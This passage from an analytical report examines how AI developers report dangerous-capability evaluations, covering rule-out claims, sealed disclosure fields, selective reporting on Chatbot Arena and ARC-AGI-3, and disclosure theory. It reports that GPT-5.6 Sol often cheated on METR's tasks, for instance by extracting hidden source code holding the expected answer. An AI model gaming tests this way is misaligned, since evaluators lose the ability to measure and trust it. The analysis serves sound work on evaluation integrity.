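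OpenAI had stated the answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out, so OpenAI had not hidden anything. If the format had been in a structured field, software could have warned readers not to compare the 59 percent score with scores on the harder version. Software could not have revealed the nine-point improvement, because finding it required a new test by people with access to both models.

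Developers can also disclose results only for the tests they chose to run. In the Apex 2.7 example, readers see the 63.7 percent figure only because the imaginary developer ran the model under its strongest conditions. Under STREAM, a developer that tried no alternative conditions can still get full credit if it says so and explains why. This is reasonable for a standard that grades reporting, but it means a developer could earn a perfect score without knowing what its model can do.

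If Example Lab admitted that it had tried Heron 2 only without tools, a critic could still fairly object that 41 percent did not support its rule-out claim. The critic would not know that the claim was false, because nobody would have obtained the 66 percent result. More complete reporting is therefore better at exposing weakly supported claims than at finding dangerous abilities that the testers missed. That helps when the public expects the developer to justify its claim, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether the model is dangerous.

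### A rule-out claim from September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of its system card, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Its stated reason is that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

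An outsider can assess this claim with the questions Reed and colleagues used. The summary states a conclusion and links it to evidence, as the standard's interpretation group requires. It also implies that a model without those weaknesses would have changed the conclusion. To make that testable, a developer would have to specify how much improvement counts and on which tasks. One possible condition is that specialists rate the model's research plans as highly as those of experienced scientists in at least half of cases.

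The elicitation criteria matter most here, because the claim depends on model weaknesses. For example, the poor strategic judgement that helped keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 may come from the model or from how the testers used it. Attackers could supply some of that judgement themselves or write software that makes the model reconsider its plans. A comparison with Mythos 5.1 also requires similar elicitation for both models, since they can look equally weak if the testers worked harder on the older one. STREAM has no criterion specifically for applying a conclusion about one model to another. The closest is its requirement to explain an alternative comparison when there is no human baseline.

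The inheritance goes further than Opus 5.5. On its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its model reports, Anthropic (2026) rules out CB-2 for two smaller models largely by comparing them with stronger ones. Together, the claims form a chain:

```text
Model        Why Anthropic places it below CB-2
Haiku 5.5    less capable than the models below, which are under CB-2
Sonnet 5.5   less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests
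Opus 5.5     close to Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses
Mythos 5.1   weaknesses found in its own evaluations
```

It makes sense to test the strongest models most thoroughly. Anthropic used only automated tests of Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities because the model is not at the frontier. But the conclusions about the other three models depend heavily on the uncertain conclusion about Mythos 5.1. If someone showed that better elicitation removed the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1, the other three claims would need to be reassessed. A claim graph would mark every claim in the chain as challenged, while a reader of four separate documents might not notice the connection.

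Calling one model "stronger" or "weaker" than another also oversimplifies the comparisons. On one part of a test about RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Anthropic's wording is also slightly puzzling. It estimates that Sonnet 5.5's abilities with novel weapons are similar to or below those of Opus 5, but it describes Haiku 5.5 as below Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which seems to place Sonnet 5.5 above Opus 5. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, and neither affects the rule-out claim. Readers can notice the tension only because Anthropic published both comparisons, and the underlying scores would probably resolve it.

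The meaning of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold used to concern assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds stricter. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below CB-2, though it considered that judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A reader who knew only the old wording could easily misunderstand that result, so a linked claim should point to a dated version of the threshold, not just its name.

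Outside testing could provide some reassurance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the organisations that tested the model before release, but does not specify in that sentence which risks each one examined. In the executive summary, Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research, but mentions none in the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons. An outsider can therefore reconstruct Anthropic's reasoning and identify the judgement that matters most, but cannot verify that judgement from the comparison alone. Structured claims would make the reconstruction faster and more reliable, but someone would still need to test whether the weaknesses are real.

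### Who reads the reports

Some people do read these reports closely. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, points out that Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, yet Anthropic gave it less restrictive biology safeguards than Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with tighter safeguards. Anthropic said this was because Opus 5 had other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and misjudging the scope of tasks. A careful reader without a laboratory could see that the decision depended on these limitations and ask whether they justified it, but answering would take an expert and probably access to the models.

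Journalists also find important facts in long documents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses misalignment for more than sixty pages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure in a later section. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

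This shows that someone may read even the later sections of a very long report. But the disclosure was about safeguards, and its importance was obvious to a general reader. A reader has to know a procedure to see that a virology benchmark omits the procedure's hardest step. Few people do, and most of them have other work.

With machine-checkable evaluation records, an outside virologist could find every report that rules out a dangerous capability based on a multiple-choice test without a human baseline, and read only those. Software could also list the tests whose elicitation fields had changed since the previous model. Neither search requires scientific judgment, so the virologist could spend the time on questions that do.

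Timing is harder to improve because developers usually publish a model report when they release the model, so public readers start work after people can already use it. If they find a serious problem, the company can restrict access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has released. STREAM asks how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which at least shows whether its own staff had time to consider them.

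### Hazardous details and sealed fields

The strongest reason to withhold information is that it could help someone build a weapon. Reports can reveal technical details, and they can also attract attackers' attention to a possibility they had not considered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*:

| Tier | Audience | What the audience sees |
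|---|---|---|
| 1 | the public | the research question, general methods, models tested, task examples, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and methods of enhancing the model |
| 3 | those directly responsible for managing the risk | specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

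These are general recommendations, and the right tier for some information depends on the result. A developer might normally name the model it tested, for example, but keep the name private if the test revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit.

The tiers help separate good reasons for secrecy from weak ones. None of the three 2025 reports contained a sample question. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that public benchmark reports include one, with any hazardous words removed, so danger is a poor reason to omit it. Elicitation is a harder case because the Forum places model enhancements, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning, in the second tier, but many of the experts it consulted wanted them to be public. It suggests that developers could publish the number of hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools, and keep the details for trusted readers.

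Some experts also told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the details are less hazardous, because the model cannot do the harmful task. Outsiders need those details to judge whether the testers looked hard enough. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may reasonably publish little more than the overall level of risk. However, this makes favourable and unfavourable results harder to compare, because the amount disclosed depends on the result.

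STREAM offers a way to handle details that must stay secret. A developer can leave them out without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it has shared them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a public statement about them. An evaluation record could do this with a sealed field. The reader sees that the information exists and who has reviewed it, but not the information itself. The following entry for Heron 2 uses invented fields:

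```json
"elicitation": {
  "public": {
    "refusal_training_removed": true,
    "tools": ["web search", "code"],
    "person_hours": 160
  },
  "sealed": {
    "contents": "all prompts and scaffolding code",
    "sha256": "5e1c...a907",
    "reviewer": "Calder Institute",
    "finding": "adequate for a skilled attacker, except that nobody tried fine-tuning"
  }
}
```

Before publication, Example Lab puts the prompts and code in a file, adds a long random string and publishes the file's hash. Without the random string, an outsider might guess a short secret, such as the name of a pathogen, and confirm the guess by computing its hash. The Calder Institute receives the file, checks that it matches the hash and publishes its finding.

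The finding is the most valuable part of the entry above because readers learn from it what standard the reviewer applied and which method the testers left out. Readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that the institute had "reviewed the elicitation", because it could have reviewed the file and found it inadequate. A critic who thinks that attackers could fine-tune Heron 2 can challenge the rule-out claim without seeing any prompts. The hash does not show that the file is complete or that the reviewer is competent, so readers still need to know who chose the reviewer, who paid for the work and what else the reviewer could see.

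METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that an outsider with confidential information can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR received non-public material from the company and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR kept that conclusion in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

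The case concerns automated research rather than weapons, and a finding of inadequate support does not mean that the risk is high. Still, METR had what a reviewer of a sealed field needs: more information than the public, an understanding of the subject and the freedom to disagree. But Anthropic chose to share the material, and a developer that expected a negative review might not share it.

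## How selective reporting distorts evaluation results

A developer that expects a negative review can withhold material from the reviewer and hide unfavourable results from everyone. If Example Lab tests Heron 2 ten times and publishes one score, readers cannot tell whether the company chose that run before or after seeing the other nine.

Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others, depending on how they came out. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the developer would still have published a result if the score had been very different. The developer's motive doesn't matter. Suppose an engineer at Example Lab investigates every surprisingly low score, finds bugs behind some of them and reruns those tests, but never investigates a surprisingly high score. Each correction may be justified, but the published scores will still be too high on average.

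Strategic reporting means choosing what to test, publish or leave out in order to influence a reader's decision. It often involves selective reporting, but either can happen without the other. An engineer who reports only some results may have no wish to influence anybody. A developer reports strategically if it avoids testing its model with tools because it fears the result, even when it publishes every score it has.

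A developer fabricates a result by publishing a score that no run produced. An attestation could expose an invented score, but selectively reported scores come from real runs and would pass.

A developer can also train a model on the test questions or close copies of them. Even a complete report of every run would then overstate the model's ability. Outsiders find such training hard to rule out. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, kept their partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. These facts do not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them.

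Honest summaries also leave results out, but the rule for what to leave out does not depend on the scores. Example Lab could, for instance, publish the average of its ten runs, or only the tests that its safety policy already names.

### What a developer can select

Selection can happen at any step between planning a test and describing its result. Example Lab could make Heron 2 look more capable or less dangerous in these ways:

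| What it selects | To make Heron 2 look capable | To make Heron 2 look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | publish the tests on which it leads | publish a general biology quiz and omit the laboratory test |
| Model variants | report the version that people liked best | report the version whose refusal training lowered its scores |
| Runs | report the highest of ten | report the lowest of ten |
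| Settings | allow tools and long reasoning | allow no tools and one-token answers |
| Scoring rules | give credit for partly correct answers | count refusals as inability |
| Comparison models | use rivals' scores from a weaker setup | use a stronger model that is already public |
| Thresholds | call 60 percent "expert level" after scoring 62 | set the danger line at 45 percent after scoring 42 |

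Developers can make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, because models have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimated the general ability of 179 models and used those estimates to predict their scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A report with only coding tests would therefore make Claude look stronger than it is overall, and one with only image tests would do the same for Gemini, even if every score were correct.

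### The lowest of ten runs

Selecting among runs can change a conclusion even when the runs differ only by chance. Suppose Heron 2 would answer 50 percent of a certain kind of question correctly in the long run, and Example Lab treats any score of 45 percent or more as a sign of danger. On a 100-question test, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the threshold is one standard error below the true accuracy. If scores are normally distributed, a single run falls below 45 percent about 16 percent of the time.

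The chance that all ten independent runs reach the threshold is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so at least one falls below it about 82 percent of the time. Counting whole questions exactly lowers the chance of falling below from 16 to 14 percent for a single run, and from 82 to 77 percent for at least one of ten, because a score of exactly 45 doesn't count as below. The lowest of ten such scores averages about 42 percent, which is about 1.54 standard errors below the true value.

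If Example Lab published only that run, its evaluation record would state a score of 0.42 and a standard error of 0.049. Both numbers would be correct for the run, and the score would match the item-level data. But the standard error measures the chance variation in a single run chosen in advance, so it is misleading for the lowest of ten runs. The average of all ten runs would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and would fall below 45 percent less than one time in a thousand.

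Runs are rarely fully independent. If Example Lab reuses the same 100 questions, a lucky or unlucky choice of questions affects all ten scores alike. At a temperature of 0, the model may give the same answers every time, which leaves nothing to select. For an intermediate case, suppose Heron 2 has an 85 percent chance of getting each question right in one half of the set and a 15 percent chance in the other half. The correlation between runs is then about 0.5. The lowest of ten scores averages about 44.6 percent, and the chance that at least one falls below the threshold drops from 82 to about 54 percent, which is still more than three times the chance for a single run.

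A longer test also reduces the effect. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and even ten independent runs have less than a 1 percent chance of producing a score below 45. But a longer test helps only when the runs differ by chance. In the earlier example, Heron 2 scored 66 percent with tools and 41 percent without them because the tools improved its performance, and a developer could choose between those two results however many questions the test had.

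### Selling a model and ruling out a danger

The same ten runs can support opposite claims. The highest score averages about 58 percent and the lowest about 42 percent, so Example Lab could advertise the high score to customers and cite the low one in its safety argument without inventing either. Developers generally gain from high scores when they are selling a model and from low scores when they are ruling out a danger. Readers can therefore look first at the claim a score supports to see which way it might be biased.

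Sometimes the same score both promotes a model and indicates its risk. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench as an achievement. The test measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and the same post states that Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

According to a note below the results, each score is the model's maximum at any level of reasoning effort. This rule is sensible for a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would use whichever level worked best. In marketing, it flatters the model, particularly if the developer tried more levels on its own model than on its rivals', because each extra attempt is another chance to get a higher score by luck.

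### Llama 4

A public case of variant selection began in April 2025, when Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. Visitors to LMArena, a public ranking also known as Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

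Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models. But there was no indication that the results were not from the freely available version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

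The operators also published more than 2,000 of the votes, together with the answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Llama 4's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The public version ranked 32nd when the operators added it, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

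This could mislead readers even though real people cast the votes and the experimental model's score was genuine. Attesting to the score would have helped only if someone had also compared the tested weights with the released ones.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. The quoted remark doesn't identify the benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence about Meta's other scores than the published votes are about this one.

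### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Llama 4's experimental version was one of many that Meta had tried. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models that developers were testing under false names. They counted 27 such models from Meta, all in March, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images.

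A developer could test many variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the highest rating, which Singh and colleagues call a best-of-*N* strategy. Chatbot Arena estimates each model's rating from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents, and every rating contains some luck. As with Example Lab's ten runs, the highest of several ratings is therefore higher on average than the rating of a single entry.

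Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena's operators objected in *Our Response* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but selective reporting turns such noise into higher published ratings. Each rating had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Publishing only the better of two identical entries would therefore add about 6 points on average. The experiment is consistent with this effect, but one pair of copies is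 too few to measure its size.

The main disagreement is over how much a developer could gain from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new visitors voted.

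The two sides are partly describing different things. Arena is right that the part of the gain due to luck fades as new votes come in. But some variants may also be better at winning votes, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. I find that persuasive if the developer releases the winning variant and readers want to know which model voters prefer. Llama 4's developer did not release the winning variant. The argument also fails when someone treats the rating as a measure of general ability, since a model may win votes with longer answers and more formatting.

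Arena initially defended its policy by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a company could still submit dozens of models and publish only the best, which hides useful information about how often its attempts fail. If Meta's other 26 variants scored far below the winner, for example, seeing their scores would have given readers a reason to look for something unusual about the winner.

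Arena later promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but a developer that tested exactly 10 models would avoid the label.

Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about fairness. They found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and Arena had its own reputation to defend.

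The study provides good evidence that developers could report results selectively and that some tested many variants. It does not show how much Meta or Google gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of those companies' private models.

Testing more variants also gives a developer more of the prompts visitors write. In another experiment, increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Using the data this way is closer to training on the test than to selective reporting. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

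### A search for selection across benchmarks

In a different kind of study, Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of strategic reporting. They wanted to place models on a common scale even when the models had been tested on different benchmarks. Their formula resembles the one from item response theory, but it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark rather than to each question. It also allows scores to rise faster with ability on some benchmarks than on others.

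Ho and colleagues then asked whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that developers like to report. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight AI developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, comparing nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten that none of the eight developers had reported. If developers favoured benchmarks on which their models scored well, or trained towards those benchmarks, the optimized-for group should give higher estimates of ability.

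It did, but only by 0.12 units, which is two to three months of progress at the pace of the leading models. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the difference each time. Random groups often produced a gap at least as large (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37). They therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported scores strategically.

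With 19 benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The average p-value was 0.22, so the gap would probably have needed to be one and a half to two times as large to be significant. The grouping may also have hidden some selective reporting. If only Anthropic reported a benchmark, because Claude did well on it, the researchers would also have counted it as "optimized-for" when they estimated Gemini's ability. If each company favoured the subjects its own models did best on, the effects could partly cancel out.

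The data also contain little trace of the practices described earlier in this section. Many scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, so developers could not choose which run to report. When a model had results from several settings, the researchers kept the highest. They also avoided models heavily optimised for one benchmark. A developer could have tested 27 private variants, or repeated a test for dangerous capabilities until the score was low, without affecting the comparison.

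Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, though Ho and colleagues published their code for others to check. Their result is evidence against large, industry-wide inflation of scores through the choice of benchmarks. It provides very little evidence about rule-out claims, because the test is designed to detect scores that are too high.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

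Sometimes a tester obtains very different numbers from a single set of runs. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness.

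METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments solves the problem. A model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly, so counting every attempt as a failure can make it look weaker than it is. Finding a hidden answer is a skill, but not the one the task was supposed to measure, so counting it as a success can make the model look stronger than it is. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

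A developer that publishes only one of the three horizons could choose the one that suits its purpose. It could use the longest to advertise the model. It could use the shortest to argue that Sol cannot automate AI research, because Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. All three could appear in an evaluation record under the same metric name.

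METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement. It also identified 11.3 hours as the result of its standard method, so readers can see that it did not invent a new rule for this model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

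METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A developer's choice of which scores to share can therefore influence even an outside tester's conclusion, if the tester needs those scores to fill a gap in its own results.

### Two test setups for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, which a model has to learn by playing. Its creators, a foundation called ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and lets the model decide which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. In Astra's case, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's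 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the main test set at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published all of these scores, but OpenAI's launch post included only 99.9 percent for Astra. A footnote says that Astra ran with changes to two settings, but not that the 7.8 percent shown beside it for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a different setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies Sol's score as a Standard result and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without this caveat. On the Standard harness, the score rose about eightfold, from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, whereas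 the two scores OpenAI published differ by a factor of almost thirteen.

OpenAI had argued for its setup about five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, instead keep the reasoning and summarise the history. With those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The 7.8 percent figure comes from different games, but the result strongly suggests that Sol would also have scored higher in the launch table with Astra's setup.

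Both setups are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers use. But it may matter that OpenAI started looking for faults in the harness because Sol's scores were puzzlingly low. Like the engineer who checks only disappointing results, a company can make a valid correction and still bias its reports if it never questions the scores it likes.

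A developer that wanted to rule out a danger could do the opposite of what OpenAI did, choosing the Standard harness at low effort and truthfully reporting 17.5 percent for a model that can reach 99.9 percent.

Some other numbers in the launch post changed after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test had fallen from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours. Sol's reported rate also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. According to TNW, Astra's figure later returned to 4.2 percent. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the reported score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, dropped from 87.8 to 78 percent and then settled at 83 percent.

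OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of each model's performance. Several changes favoured Astra, but two of Anthropic's health-care scores and Sol's result on a newer version of ExploitBench rose. TNW reports two interpretations. Anka Reuel, who also worked on Evaluation Cards, and Mike Hardy, both at Stanford, call the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replies that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

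Outsiders cannot tell from the archived pages which interpretation is right. They would also need to know which scores OpenAI rechecked, why it chose those, and what happened in the runs it did not publish.

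## Whether structured formats restrain or aid strategic reporting

Readers who cannot see a developer's unpublished runs can still draw conclusions from its silence. In disclosure theory, economists study when to draw such conclusions about people who hold evidence and can choose whether to show it. Their work shows what readers must know before they count silence against a developer.

### When silence counts as bad news

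Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box exactly, vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing from a vague label and discloses the exact number.

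*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal them but not misreport them. A salesman can always get the product's true value by revealing everything, so none accepts less. Buyers who understand the salesmen's motives pay the true value on average, and since no salesman gets less than that, none can get more.

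The argument holds only if the seller has the evidence, buyers know this, nobody can fake the evidence, and showing it costs nothing. Attestation could prevent some kinds of faking, and a common file format could lower the cost, but readers cannot learn from either whether unpublished evidence exists. Milgrom noted that his result relies on an extreme assumption about what buyers can check, since they can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

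Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or check. A car maker can instead offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers become suspicious of anything less than full cover. Warranties are little help with dangerous capabilities, because the equivalent of a breakdown is the disaster that the tests are meant to prevent.

Milgrom's other result concerns buyers who can take in only some of the data. The salesman shows them the most favourable pieces, and they assume the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. If Example Lab has ten results that favour Heron 2 to different degrees and its summary has room for three, a sensible reader assumes the other seven are no better than the weakest of those three. The reader can make this correction only if they know there were ten results. Milgrom suggested treating the number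 of pieces as something buyers can't verify, but did not pursue the idea.

### When readers don't know whether evidence exists

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derive what happens in that case, and the same method works for a dangerous-capability test.

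Suppose a model's safety score on a test is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), and its developer has a result with probability *p*. Readers can't distinguish a developer with no result from one that is hiding a result. Every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible, so it publishes any result above some threshold *t*.

Readers who encounter silence are therefore looking at a mixture. Untested models are a share 1 − *p* of the total and have an average safety of 1/2. Tested models below the threshold are a share *pt* and average *t*/2. The best estimate for a silent developer's model is the average of the whole mixture:

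```text
(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2
------------------
  (1 − p) + p·t
```

A developer whose result is exactly *t* does equally well by publishing it or staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *p*·*t*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0. The solutions are:

| Chance that a result exists (*p*) | Threshold for publishing (*t*) | Silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
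| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | nobody stays silent |

With 1,000 developers and *p* at 0.5, about 500 have results and 207 of those stay silent. Readers can't tell which silent developers have results, so they value all 707 silent developers' models at 0.41. This benefits the 207 developers who are hiding results, which average 0.21, and hurts the 500 whose models are untested and average 0.5.

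The threshold is always below the average, so developers publish some disappointing results because silence would look worse. Smith also shows that, when results follow a normal distribution, the share that developers disclose doesn't depend on the distribution's average or spread. If every model became safer by the same amount and readers knew it, developers would still withhold the same share of results.

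A format therefore helps against omission only if it reveals that the developer ran a test. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1999) supports this with a model in which investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosure. An evaluation record describes a run that somebody chose to publish, so adding fields to it reveals nothing about runs that have no record. Evaluation Cards deliberately omit much of what happens before publication. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and commitments made before a run to preregistration systems, because required fields with no published source would discourage people from using the cards.

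A large collection of records can still raise readers' estimate of *p*. If a developer published a virology score for five models in a row but not for the sixth, readers can reasonably assume that it ran the test on the sixth too. Software can find this gap in seconds. The inference is more reliable for routine tests than for unusual ones, such as an attempt to fine-tune a model for weapons work, which readers have little reason to think the developer tried.

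Developers can also hide bad results when tests sometimes fail to produce an answer. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. AI evaluations have many inconclusive runs, because models refuse, software discards answers and agents cheat. If developers had to label these runs as inconclusive and attach the item-level errors, they would find it harder to pass off a bad result as inconclusive.

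Developers may also withhold results because disclosure is costly. Smith describes a model by Verrecchia in which disclosure costs an amount *c*. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a developer that certainly has a result publishes it only if it is above a threshold *t*, where *t* − *c* = *t*/2, so the threshold is twice the cost. At a cost of 0.1, the developer withholds results in the lowest fifth of the scale, and halving the cost halves that share. A format can save staff time and so lead developers to publish some results they would otherwise withhold. It does much less to reduce the cost of revealing a hazardous prompt or a commercial secret. Readers in this model also judge silence less harshly because they know that costs can explain it.

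### Testing in private

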